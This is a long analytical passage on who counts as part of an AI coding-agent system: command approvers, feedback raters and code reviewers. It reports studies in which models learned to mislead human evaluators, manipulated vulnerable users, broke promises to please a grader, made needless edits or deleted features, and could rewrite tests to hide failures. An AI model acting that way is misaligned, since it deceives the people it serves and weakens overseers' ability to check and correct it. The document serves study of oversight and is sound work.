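Ana approves commands on behalf of a company, but most people in Anthropic's figures approve work they asked for themselves, so the approver is also the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that this double role causes problems, because the same person has to pursue a goal and look for reasons to stop. It also argues that long use of automation weakens the skills that oversight needs.

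A user responding to an approval prompt has to both notice danger and decide whether they want the command to run. The classifier can take over the first job, so by the replaceability test, noticing danger is a sub-function that a machine can perform. It can't take over the second in the same way, because its information about what the user wants has to come from the user. It checks the user's messages, most of the actions the agent attempts and the file of standing instructions for signs that the user authorised the action.

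In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined in March, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the code's shared history. An approval prompt would have let the user refuse that particular command, but in auto mode a model has to infer the user's answer from something they wrote earlier, perhaps with another problem in mind.

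If a user tells the agent "don't push", meaning that it shouldn't send its changes to the shared repository, the classifier blocks such actions until the user lifts the ban. However, the ban isn't stored as a rule and can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. To allow a blocked action, the user has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, rather than give general permission. For a firmer guarantee, a company can write an "ask" rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, this forces a prompt for chosen commands even in auto mode, so a person again decides whether those commands run.

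Prompts also return if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Someone who sees one prompt a day may read it more carefully than someone who sees twenty an hour, but they may have spent the past hour on something else. The prompt concerns a kind of action that the classifier has just been blocking, and if they approve it, auto mode resumes. In Anthropic's test, people approved 800 commands that the classifier would have blocked, so approving out of habit here could undo the classifier's protection.

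Auto mode might or might not have saved the ticket company's database. The harness removes the agent's own descriptions before the classifier sees a command, so "Reset the test database" would not have misled the classifier as it misled Ana. But the classifier would have seen Ben's instruction file, which still labeled the live address as the test copy. By default, it blocks commands that would destroy a database the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. It might have stopped the reset for that reason, or it might have treated Ben's outdated line as permission. An ask rule for database commands would have returned the decision to Ana, among far fewer prompts, but she would still have needed to know which server was live.

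The agent may influence even a person's decision about what they want. For Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a realistic statistical task to do with Claude Code. Some choices in such work have more than one reasonable answer, and the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time. A person can therefore make every important decision in a project and still mostly pass on the agent's preferences. This is a reason to ask users what they want before the agent recommends an option.

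Users of auto mode remain responsible even though a classifier approves commands for them. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," the engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck. But users rarely see a command before it runs, so they don't know enough to be fairly blamed for it. They do know which mode they chose, what they wrote in the request and whether the agent could reach live data, and an employer can fairly hold them to account for those choices. An employer that instead blames them for a single command, which they didn't approve with a keystroke as Ana did, puts them in a moral crumple zone.

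## Raters whose judgments train the model

The ticket company could put Ana back in charge of routine commands at any time by returning the agent to Manual mode, but it has no setting that would bring back the feedback raters. They made their last comparison about a year before the database reset, and the model has run without them since. Analyses disagree about whether raters belong to an AI system mostly because some look at the model's training and others at its use.

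### Two time scales

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, define an AI system as a model, including any adjustment through human feedback, plus any input and output filters. This definition includes the effect of the ratings but not the raters. Yet they also call AI systems sociotechnical, because the technology needs both humans and machines in order to work as intended, and note that annotators' opinions and demographics can affect what a system can do. These statements can both be true if the definition describes the finished product and the remark about annotators describes how it was made.

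The tests give different results for the two periods. As with Ana, applying them to raters is an extrapolation.

| Test | While the developer collects ratings | After release, with frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| The function needs the raters, and someone can redesign the job | Inside, if the function is to produce a model people prefer | Outside |
| The task's information passes through them | Inside | Outside |
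| The process cannot produce an output without them | Inside the process of labelling | Outside |
| The model cannot change them at will | Environment | No longer present |
| They have a duty while the system runs | Inside | Outside |

A runtime boundary excludes the raters, which suits the ticket company because it can't hire, train or instruct them. The AI developer can, so a boundary around the whole training cycle suits it better. The adaptation test is another reason to include the training cycle, because a frozen policy usually fails that test.

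Even within the training cycle, raters may be active only briefly. They may finish their ratings before the developer starts using the reward model to update the language model's weights.

A product such as ChatGPT can continue under the same name while the model behind it is replaced many times. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the responses. Their work comes too late to affect those conversations but can influence the next ChatGPT model. An analyst studying ChatGPT as a service over two years should therefore count the raters as part of the system, while one testing a single fixed model should leave them out.

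### At most one bit per choice

A rater who picks the better of two outputs supplies at most one bit, as much as a fair coin. Write C for the full list of choices from n comparisons and W for the weights that result from training. Then

I(C;W) ≤ H(C) ≤ n bits

because the weights can't hold more information about the choices than the choices themselves contain. A million two-way comparisons therefore carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph.

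The true amount of information is lower because choices are partly predictable. If the reward model's scores already imply a 73 percent chance that a rater will pick one output, the choice adds 0.84 bits on average. If they imply near certainty, it adds almost nothing. Some of the information also reflects a rater's haste or boredom rather than a preference.

This bound applies only to the raters' choices. The model writes the outputs they compare, and the developer selects the requests, so training as a whole can draw on much more than a million bits. A small amount of information can also have a large effect. For example, whether an agent usually asks before deleting something is a yes-or-no question, but the answer would have mattered a great deal to the ticket company.

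Now let X be everything in the model's input when it later answers a request, and let Y be the answer. Then

I(Y;C|W,X) = 0

so the running model is informationally closed with respect to the raters' old choices. None of the million bits was new when the agent wrote its reset command. Ana's keystroke could still have added something that the weights and the input did not determine. The raters still influenced the answer, but only through the weights.

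### Inside a rating organisation

Raters can also supply more than a choice between two outputs. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, give an unusually full account of how they organised such work. They wanted models to describe short videos accurately, and hired mainly people who make videos for a living, such as filmmakers and motion designers. The work goes through five steps:

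1. Workers label visual features that are easy to miss, such as camera shake.
2. A model drafts a caption from the labels.
3. A captioner writes a critique that states what is wrong or missing and how to fix it.
4. The model rewrites the caption, and the captioner revises the critique until the caption is right.
5. A reviewer checks the critique and the caption and corrects any remaining mistakes.

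The corrected caption counts as the preferred output and the draft as the rejected one, so nobody has to choose between two captions. The critiques average 27 to 63 words, depending on which aspect of the video they concern, and can carry far more than one bit of information.

More than 600 people applied. New workers typically needed six weeks to three months of paid training to reach 90 percent accuracy on test videos. About 20 went on to write critiques, and about eight of those became reviewers. The managers, who are also the paper's authors, randomly check reviewers' work and decide appeals.

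A captioner earns $30 for a set of ten videos with five captions each, plus a $5 bonus if every task in the set is at least 90 percent accurate. The captioner loses $5, $10 or $15 if accuracy on any task falls to 70, 50 or 30 percent. The work takes about 15 minutes per video, so a captioner who does all of it earns a base rate of about $12 an hour, which the largest deduction halves.

Reviewers earn $15 for a set that needs little correction and up to $35 for a very bad one. This pays them for the extra work, but it also gives them a reason to find mistakes that aren't there. Appeals and spot checks discourage this. Captioners can see how a reviewer changed their work and ask for a new grade. If spot checks reveal major problems with a reviewer's work, the reviewer must redo the batch, and managers suspend the reviewer after three such incidents.

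Cen and colleagues measured what the reviewers contribute by training a model on critiques from before and after the final check, then testing how often it scored a corrected caption above the draft. Guessing would succeed half the time. The model succeeded 73.1 percent of the time with unchecked critiques and 89.8 percent with checked ones. It reached only 62 percent with critiques written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could watch the videos. The test captions came from the same organisation, so part of the gain may be closer agreement with its house style. Even so, a boundary around this training process that excluded the eight part-time reviewers would leave out people whose work made a large difference.

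### The guidelines

If we trace information as Hutchins did, we can follow it back past the captioners to a document that Cen and colleagues spent a year writing with more than 100 professionals. It defines about 200 visual features, with examples and rules for difficult cases. For instance, it defines a "bird's-eye view" as a shot from directly above, whereas untrained workers had used the term for any shot from a high place.

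When a captioner corrects this term in a draft, the definition passes from the guidelines into the critique, then the new caption, and finally the model's weights. The captioner noticed where the camera was pointing, but other people had decided what to call it. An analyst who started tracing at the captioner's keyboard would wrongly credit the captioner with both the observation and the terminology.

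A mistake in the guidelines spreads the same way. Careful workers reproduce it more consistently than careless ones, and reviewers who check against the same document have no reason to object. Ben's outdated instruction file similarly misled Ana.

In the extreme case, anyone with the guidelines and the outputs could predict every rating. The raters would then add no information of their own, even though the process depended on them for every label, and the developer might as well give the guidelines to a model. In the video project, that would have been a mistake, at least with the model Cen and colleagues tried.

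### Who does the rating now

Developers have nevertheless used models as raters for years. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described "constitutional AI", in which a model compares outputs using written principles and a developer trains on its choices. There seems to be no public figure for the share of feedback that now comes from models, but people clearly still provide a great deal of it. According to an internal document cited by Cox, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

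Part of the work has moved from comparing outputs to writing standards. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report whose title means "their new job is teaching AI to replace them", says that AI companies pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their own fields. They do this because a program can check whether code runs, but no simple test can determine whether a financial analysis is good. Mercor, which recruits these professionals, says that about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week. For the question of where the system's boundary lies, someone who writes criteria is closer to the people who write the guidelines than to a rater.

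The distinction between human and AI feedback is also less clear in practice than in a contract. The contractors Cox interviewed are not allowed to use AI for their work, and employers have dismissed several people for doing so. Some of the judgments an analyst records as human may therefore have come from AI, and the developer may not know which.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the workforce as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who rate in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Some raters are reporters, and in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, one who had worked for Meta says that if a model were a vehicle, "humans would be the fuel". The comparison fits training better than the released model, which keeps running after the raters have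 left.

Social scientists studied such work before chatbots made it a large business. In their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri described people whose labour sustains services that customers think are automatic. They argued that automation creates new tasks of this kind as it takes over old ones. Lilly Irani, who studied Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, argued that a software interface between employers and workers lets programmers treat people as computing infrastructure, and so see themselves as builders of technology rather than managers of labour.

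Raters' work is a reason to be careful with the runtime boundary. That boundary is correct for a frozen model, but a company can also use it to make a product look more automatic than it is. Working conditions also affect the ratings. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists low pay, unpaid training time, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among the problems of data workers in the United States. A rater who has little time and doesn't know how their work will be judged has good reason to rate by appearances.

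### Learning to influence the judge

Because a rater is part of the model's environment, a model can learn to influence the rater. Training favours outputs that score well, including those that only look good to a rater in a hurry. Classifying raters as part of the system does not change this incentive. To reduce it, the developer has to change the training, for example by giving raters more time or a source they can check.

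Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tried to measure the effect with real people. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. During training, reward models scored the answers, and a program scored well if it passed the two easiest tests. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

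| Task | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more correct. Wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence, and wrong programs were harder to read but often passed the tests the evaluators wrote.

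In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll identify serious flaws in the experiment's code. The software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to give answers that sounded correct.

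Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and reward hacking, in which the score goes up while real performance goes down, disappeared. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. Missing text alone therefore doesn't explain the original result. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The original team defended the limited information as realistic because people in a hurry can't check a long text either.

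The 2024 figures are thus poor evidence about ordinary training with paid raters, but better evidence about what happens when the judge can't see what the answer describes. Ana was in much the same position when she approved a command without a current list of servers.

Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive is real and say it has already misled people in products that learned from their users' feedback. Unlike paid raters, users judge answers to their own requests, often with a single click. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, an inspector who read the conversations of 50 randomly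 chosen users would have a 36 percent chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does.

Much of the judging in training is now automatic, which raises the question of whether a model follows its grader (the process that scores its outputs) or the people who set the grader up. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were swapped. They used training to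 instil these beliefs because a model that read them in a prompt might have recognised that it was being tested.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
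|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so most of its 78 points came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. In effect, the experiment is an adaptation test that changes the model's beliefs instead of its surroundings.

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in matters as trivial as quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's supposed preferences gained influence during training, whether they conflicted with the preferences of users, those of the company's leadership or an invented EU law. When two of these other authorities conflicted, the balance between them changed comparatively little. Two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also followed the grader's supposed preferences more than their unmodified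 counterparts did. The average effect of those preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

These results show that a model can come to treat a grader's approval as separate from its developer's wishes, and a model that manipulated human raters would rely on the same separation. However, the results come from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and they don't give a rate for any model OpenAI released. The grader was also a program, and doing what a grader rewards is not the same as manipulating a person.

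### An agent that treats itself as unfinished

Work on corrigibility, the property of letting one's developers correct one's mistakes, describes the opposite attitude toward a judge. *Hard problem of corrigibility*, a page on Arbital, a former website of explanatory articles, proposes an agent that sees itself as its programmers do, as something they may have built wrongly and may need to change. The agent would reason as if "I am incomplete and there is an outside force trying to complete me", and would regard the correction as good. If it calculated that some drastic action was extremely valuable, it would suspect the calculation and ask before acting.

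According to Arbital, making an agent uncertain about what people want is not enough. A simple version of such an agent averages over the possibilities and goes straight to the action with the best expected result. A more elaborate version treats the answer as depending on its programmers, so it has a reason to study them. But if it is capable enough, it could take them apart to learn everything about them, update its estimate, and then carry on without them, no longer needing their consent.

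The corrigible agent differs because it also doubts its own method of learning from people. Collecting more data can't remove this doubt, since the agent may be misinterpreting the data. The programmers therefore need to remain able to monitor the agent and change it.

Arbital discusses programmers, and this section extends that discussion to raters. Suppose the raters approve almost any answer that sounds confident. A model that only pursues ratings will sound confident. A corrigible model would not take advantage of the raters' habit. It would treat the habit as a fault in its own training, which the developers should be able to find and repair.

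This doesn't require counting the raters as part of the agent. In Arbital's wording, the correcting force remains outside the agent. But the agent regards itself as one component of a larger process that is still shaping it, and the raters are part of that process too. Like Ana, a rater can be both in the agent's environment and in the same system as the agent.

The idea is far from a training method. Arbital suggests that an agent might imagine that it is building another AI and might make mistakes, then ask how it would want that AI to behave. The hope is for a simple central principle that would hold whatever the builders valued, but Arbital acknowledges that nobody could easily test whether an agent had learned one, and recommends separate safeguards such as a button that suspends the agent. One reader asked whether such an agent could take anything but small steps.

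The findings of Højmark and colleagues make the testing problem more concrete. A model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. An agent could therefore accept every correction during testing because it believes testers reward this.

### What a rater can answer for

The four facts used for Ana and Ben give little reason to blame an ordinary rater if a model learns a bad habit from its ratings. Raters have a duty to apply the guidelines, and they can usually decide individual cases but not change the rule behind them. They may also know very little about the work. A Mercor worker whom 凤凰网 calls Katya wrote sample questions, ideal answers and criteria for a chatbot. Her managers called the customer "the client", and nobody told her whose model it was or what the project was for. The project stopped two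 days after she started, so she had no chance to learn what effect her work had.

Reviewers can hold raters to account much more easily than raters can hold anyone else. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers must not tell workers why they suspect them of using AI, because the explanation would make AI use easier to hide. This is understandable as a way to catch cheating, but an innocent worker would find it hard to answer the charge. The captioners in the video project were better off because they could see corrections, appeal against them and dispute the definitions. Some of their questions led to changes in the guidelines, so they also had a small part in designing the process.

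A rater can still do wrong deliberately. One contractor told Cox about choosing outputs at random or picking the worst one on purpose, but doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. If one of the ticket company's two hundred raters had done this, and all had rated equally often, about half a percent of the choices would have been sabotaged. That might not noticeably affect the model, but it might if the same person had rated most of the outputs about deleting data. The contractor deserves blame for trying to spoil the work, but neither the contractor nor the ticket company could tell what harm it did.

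The duty to explain therefore falls mainly on the AI developer. If the agent tends to proceed when it should stop and check, a rater could at most explain a few choices from a year ago, and would probably not remember them. The developer chose the requests, issued the guidelines and ran the training. If it kept records of this, it can look for the instruction or the pattern of choices that trained the model to proceed without checking.

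## Engineers who review an agent's work

Ben works on the same code as the agent, whereas the raters never saw the ticket company's software. The closest precedent for his position is two people programming together, which Nick Flor and Edwin Hutchins studied in 1991 as a case of distributed cognition. *A Distributed Cognition Account of Mature XP Teams* (Sharp and Robinson, 2006) describes their study. Two programmers had to add a "whisper" command to an adventure game of about 3,000 lines, so that a player could message just one other player. Flor and Hutchins videotaped them, logged their keystrokes, and analysed how information passed between the programmers, the computer and the documentation.

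They attributed seven properties to the system formed by the two programmers and their immediate surroundings:

- reuse of knowledge about the software
- shared goals and plans
- efficient communication
- a search through many alternatives
- joint work on ambiguous parts of a plan
- a shared memory for old plans
- division of labour

A programmer working alone can reuse knowledge or search through alternatives, but can't share a memory or divide the labour. This list of what a pair can do comes from a single episode, so other pairs may not do everything on it.

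### How much of the pair survives

The search through alternatives is best preserved, because an agent can quickly write several versions of a design. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Some interviewees now try out designs with an agent instead of discussing them first. In the survey, 44 percent agreed that code authors discuss designs with them in advance less than before, and 20 percent disagreed.

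Engineers and agents do worse at sharing goals and working through ambiguous plans together. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, reports that agents such as Claude Code ask a clarifying question in only 3 percent of turns, while users interrupt or push back in roughly half. The agent tends to settle ambiguous points itself, and the user finds out from the result. One of Newman's interviewees often asks authors whether they meant to include some piece of code, and they often did not.

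A human partner may remember a plan that the pair abandoned last month, but an agent can take it into account only if its input includes a record of it. Another interviewee blocked a change and received a very similar one a month later, although more survey respondents reported a decrease in repeated mistakes than an increase. Interviewees also found that agents miss local conventions in old or very large codebases, so the agent can't fully replace Ben's knowledge of the booking software.

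Developers and agents still divide labour, but differently from human pairs. Aranda (2011), in *The social dynamics of pair programming*, summarises a four-month study by Jan Chong and Tom Hurlbutt in which human pairs worked through a task together in largely the same role. By contrast, *Programming by Chat* (2026), which examines 11,579 sessions, describes developers who report "still not working" and leave the diagnosis to the assistant. Sending such short messages doesn't give the developer the understanding of the code that a partner in a human pair would have.

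Ben therefore most resembles a member of a pair when he steers the agent during a session, and least when he opens a finished change he never discussed with anyone. He can still belong to a larger unit. Sharp and Robinson studied whole teams, one of which included testers and a technical author who never paired with the developers but attended their meetings.

### Blocking a change before release

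Ben can reliably block a change only if the repository's settings require his approval before release. The change can then be written without his approval but not released, so he is part of the system that delivers working software. He is not part of the release of any changes that the software approves automatically, even if reviewing them is officially his job.

A company can move from the first arrangement towards the second without dismissing any reviewers. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a one-year target of doubling the number of pull requests that each engineer merged. Merging a pull request adds a proposed change to the shared code.

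| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. An approval without comment adds no more to the record than Ana's "yes", though the reviewer may have read the changes carefully.

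He and colleagues found that pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20 percent longer than others to go from first human review to merging, after adjusting for author, month and size. They also received about 9 percent more human comments, but no more rounds of review. The extra time includes waiting, so it doesn't show that reviewers spent longer reading the code.

Despite all this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. This does not show that review still worked, because the revert rate depends on how many faults authors submit, how many of them reviewers stop, and how many of the rest people notice and choose to undo. Suppose 10 in 100 changes used to contain a serious fault and reviewers stopped half of them. If only 5 in 100 of the agent's changes contain one and reviewers stop none, 5 still get through, and the revert rate would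 be the same.

He and colleagues give further reasons for caution. The company may have used AI for safer changes, and reverts don't capture incidents, undiscovered faults, or code that becomes harder to maintain. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The ticket company would probably fix Ben's outdated address this way, and then its revert rate would not reflect the four hours of lost orders. The figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't show how much reviewers contributed.

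### What a reviewer can see

How much Ben can contribute also depends on when he looks and what he looks at. The last column of this table shows how this applies to the database reset.

| What Ben reads | What it can reveal | What it leaves out | At the ticket company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan | A wrong aim or a risky step | Whether the agent will follow it | "Reset the test database" sounds harmless |
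| A code change | Mistakes in the lines themselves | Effects that depend on other code or on running systems | The old address looks as plausible as a correct one |
| A test result | Failures that the tests cover | Requirements that nobody wrote a test for | A pass doesn't identify the live server |
| A log | Which commands ran, and when | A chance to prevent them | The address is there, but the orders are gone |

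A benchmark for AI reviewers provides some evidence about the second row. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected bugs that developers had confirmed and traced each one to the change that introduced it. The bug was visible in the change itself in 46.1 percent of cases in open-source projects, but in only 22.8 percent in two large company repositories, where finding the rest required knowing the project, looking at other files, or running the program. Someone who reads only the changed lines would therefore have little chance of finding most of these bugs, however carefully they read.

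Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted faults in an agent's code to see whether people noticed. Thirty-six participants used the agent to write short Python functions, some of which contained a fault that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions stated that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39 percent. For 34 of the 43 faults they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

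Participants who fixed a fault averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed one averaged 5.8. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the faults and advanced programmers 57 percent, but the groups had only six and seven people. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

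The participants were mostly intermediate programmers in a laboratory, working with the agent on code they had asked for, so 39 percent is not an estimate of what Ben would catch. The confidence ratings are more useful to his employer, because they suggest that asking a reviewer "are you sure?" reveals little. A better test would be to give reviewers practice changes that contain a few planted faults.

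### AI reviewers between the agent and the engineer

At the company He and colleagues studied, an AI now reviews more changes than human reviewers do. The benchmark gives some idea of how well AI reviewers work. An agent receives a change without being told it contains a bug, and writes a ranked list of findings. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, listed the known bug among its top five findings in 71.9 percent of the open-source cases. It found 79.6 percent of the bugs human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2 percent of those people discovered only afterwards.

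The second figure is strong evidence that an AI reviewer can add something, because these bugs had got past whatever review the projects had. The benchmark's comparison with people is much weaker evidence. Humans alone score 50 percent only because half of the bugs were selected from those that human reviewers had caught. The 82.1 percent for humans and AI together depends on the same selection, since it combines all of that half with 64.2 percent of the other. The benchmark also counts known bugs found but not false alarms, and the models did considerably worse on the company's own code.

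Faults are particularly hard to catch when recognising them takes knowledge that isn't in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small tests with one planted bug in each of five functions. An AI reviewer found textbook errors, such as a loop that ends too early, every time. Its detection rate for bugs that only someone with knowledge of the business would recognise ranged from 0 to 100 percent. In one case, the reviewer objected to the wrong thing in all five runs and declared the faulty calculation correct. Ben's outdated address is this kind of fault, because nothing in the code shows that the servers moved.

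An AI reviewer also changes what the engineer looks at. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review programs with planted problems, sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4. Developers given the GPT-4 review kept 89 percent of its comments and mostly looked at the code it had commented on. They found more minor problems than developers without it, but did not find more of the serious ones. The review saved them no time, and neither did one that listed every planted problem, because developers had to check each comment against the code. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the detection results are dated. The effect on attention could be stronger now, since a better reviewer gives people less reason to look elsewhere.

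Ben might then be judging a list of findings instead of the change. If he also asks a model to explain the change, his judgment becomes hybrid in Baum and Laux's sense. Of the respondents asked about their own use of AI for review, 79 percent ask for such explanations. *Programming by Chat* warns that an assistant can become the only judge of its own code. A company could reduce this risk by having Ben write down his concerns before he opens the AI review.

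An AI reviewer with permission to edit becomes another author. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to review and fix five code changes that were already correct. Working alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 made needless edits in 64 percent of its runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of its runs. Fable 5.1 made needless edits in 80 percent and deleted the new feature in the other 20 percent. When an external checker reported nothing that needed action, the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs. Without such a check, Ben has to review the AI reviewer's changes as well as the original ones.

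*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that companies should stop relying on human reviewers. It holds that agents serve all four usual goals of review at least as well as people do: finding defects, enforcing standards, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of changes. Its argument that human review can't keep pace fits what He and colleagues observed, but its argument about passing on knowledge is weaker. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 62 percent said reviews now feel less like opportunities for mentoring, and 19 percent disagreed. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) finds that more than 95 percent of AI reviewers' comments concern defects or code improvements, while human reviewers also comment on testing and on understanding the code, and pass on knowledge. Projects adopted 56.5 percent of the human reviewers' suggestions and 16.6 percent of the AI's,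 though a team may accept a colleague's suggestion partly out of politeness.

If the ticket company handed all review to an AI, Ben would no longer be part of releasing a change. He could still inspect the code later and maintain the instruction file.

### Inspecting a change after release

Many changes made by agents get a human review only if someone inspects them later. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular open-source projects. Of these, 20,621 have no recorded review and another 7,625 were reviewed only by agents, so 84 percent have no recorded human reviewer. Some maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment.

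Whether code gets reviewed may depend more on who runs the agents than on the code itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines projects by AI developers and finds that someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI. For people who run fleets of agents, the share fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before they had such tools, to below 30 percent. Part of the gap between the two groups therefore comes from how these people already worked.

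If Ben reads the week's changes on Friday, he is outside the process that released them, because they took effect without him. But he is still part of the system that keeps the booking software working over months, provided he can act on what he finds. How much his review helps after the event depends on the damage. He can undo a faulty refund page in minutes, but he can't recover deleted orders by reverting code. Reviewing on Friday does let him read logs and customer complaints that no reviewer had on Monday.

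Ben's inspection also needs to be separate from his use of the agent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that people involved in reviewing agents' pull requests are often steering the agent rather than examining the code independently. If Ben has spent the afternoon telling the agent how to repair the refund page, he is partly the author of the repair, and the company needs somebody else to inspect it.

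### Changing the agent's instructions, tools and tests

When Ben edits the agent's setup, he redesigns the system from the inside, and he is part of it for as long as he maintains what he has built. The agent can produce a code change while he is on holiday, so he is not a gate that each change must pass through. But if only he may edit the instructions file, he is a gate for changes to the instructions.

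Most of what Ben edits is part of the harness, which Zhu and Cai say includes prompts, tools and checks on the agent's work. They point out that different commands or feedback can alter what an agent achieves without any change to the model's weights. Ben can therefore affect hundreds of later changes with one edit, far more than he could by reviewing them individually. By the control criterion, his edits are a stronger reason than his reviews to count him as part of the system. One bad line in the harness can also do more harm than one careless approval.

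Developers seem to value this kind of work. Newman and colleagues' respondents rated writing down unwritten knowledge for AI tools, and having authors or software check a change before a reviewer sees it, among the most helpful strategies. At the ticket company, Ben could write an automatic test for the missing check of the server's identity, which would cover every later change even if he wasn't paying attention.

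The agent may be able to edit the test, though. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) finds that, within the same projects, pull requests made with an agent's help change test code more often than those made by people alone. Many of these edits are surely legitimate, since new features need new tests. But an agent that can rewrite a failing test can remove Ben's safeguard while appearing to finish the job. Ben keeps control of what counts as finished only if the harness stops the agent from changing that test or the repository requires his approval for changes to it.

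## Recording the boundary when the tests disagree

A change to the repository's settings can remove Ben from releasing code, and auto mode removes Ana from running most commands. "Ana is part of the system" is therefore incomplete until the speaker specifies which system, during what period and by whose test. A company can record these details in six entries. The entries combine what the various tests need, though none of the tests' inventors proposed this set of entries.

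| Entry | What the ticket company might write before a safety test |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out how often a destructive command reaches live data |
| Function | Deliver working software without damaging live data |
| Period | One ordinary working week in Manual mode |
| Test | Baum and Laux's gate, applied to each risky command |
| People | Inside: whoever answers the prompts. Outside, but able to affect the result: Ben, the raters and whoever moves the servers |
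| What would change the result | Auto mode, or a standing permission for database commands |

The company should decide the system's function before it lists any people, because someone who starts with the list can usually word the function to fit it. If departments disagree about the function, the record should include each version and the boundary that follows from it.

Naming the people outside the boundary helps testers. Ben is outside the process of running a command, but the model reads his instruction file. A tester who sees his name in the record will copy the real file, with its outdated address, instead of writing a clean one for the test.

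The last entry should describe something people can observe. "If Ana becomes less careful" is too vague, but the harness can log when she grants a standing permission. She can do that with one keystroke, so a correct record may be wrong within a day, and the company needs to date it.

### The three roles under four tests

The table below applies to the function "deliver working software" when the agent runs in Manual mode, the repository requires an engineer's approval before release, and the model's weights are frozen.

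| Test | Approving operator | Feedback rater | Reviewing engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
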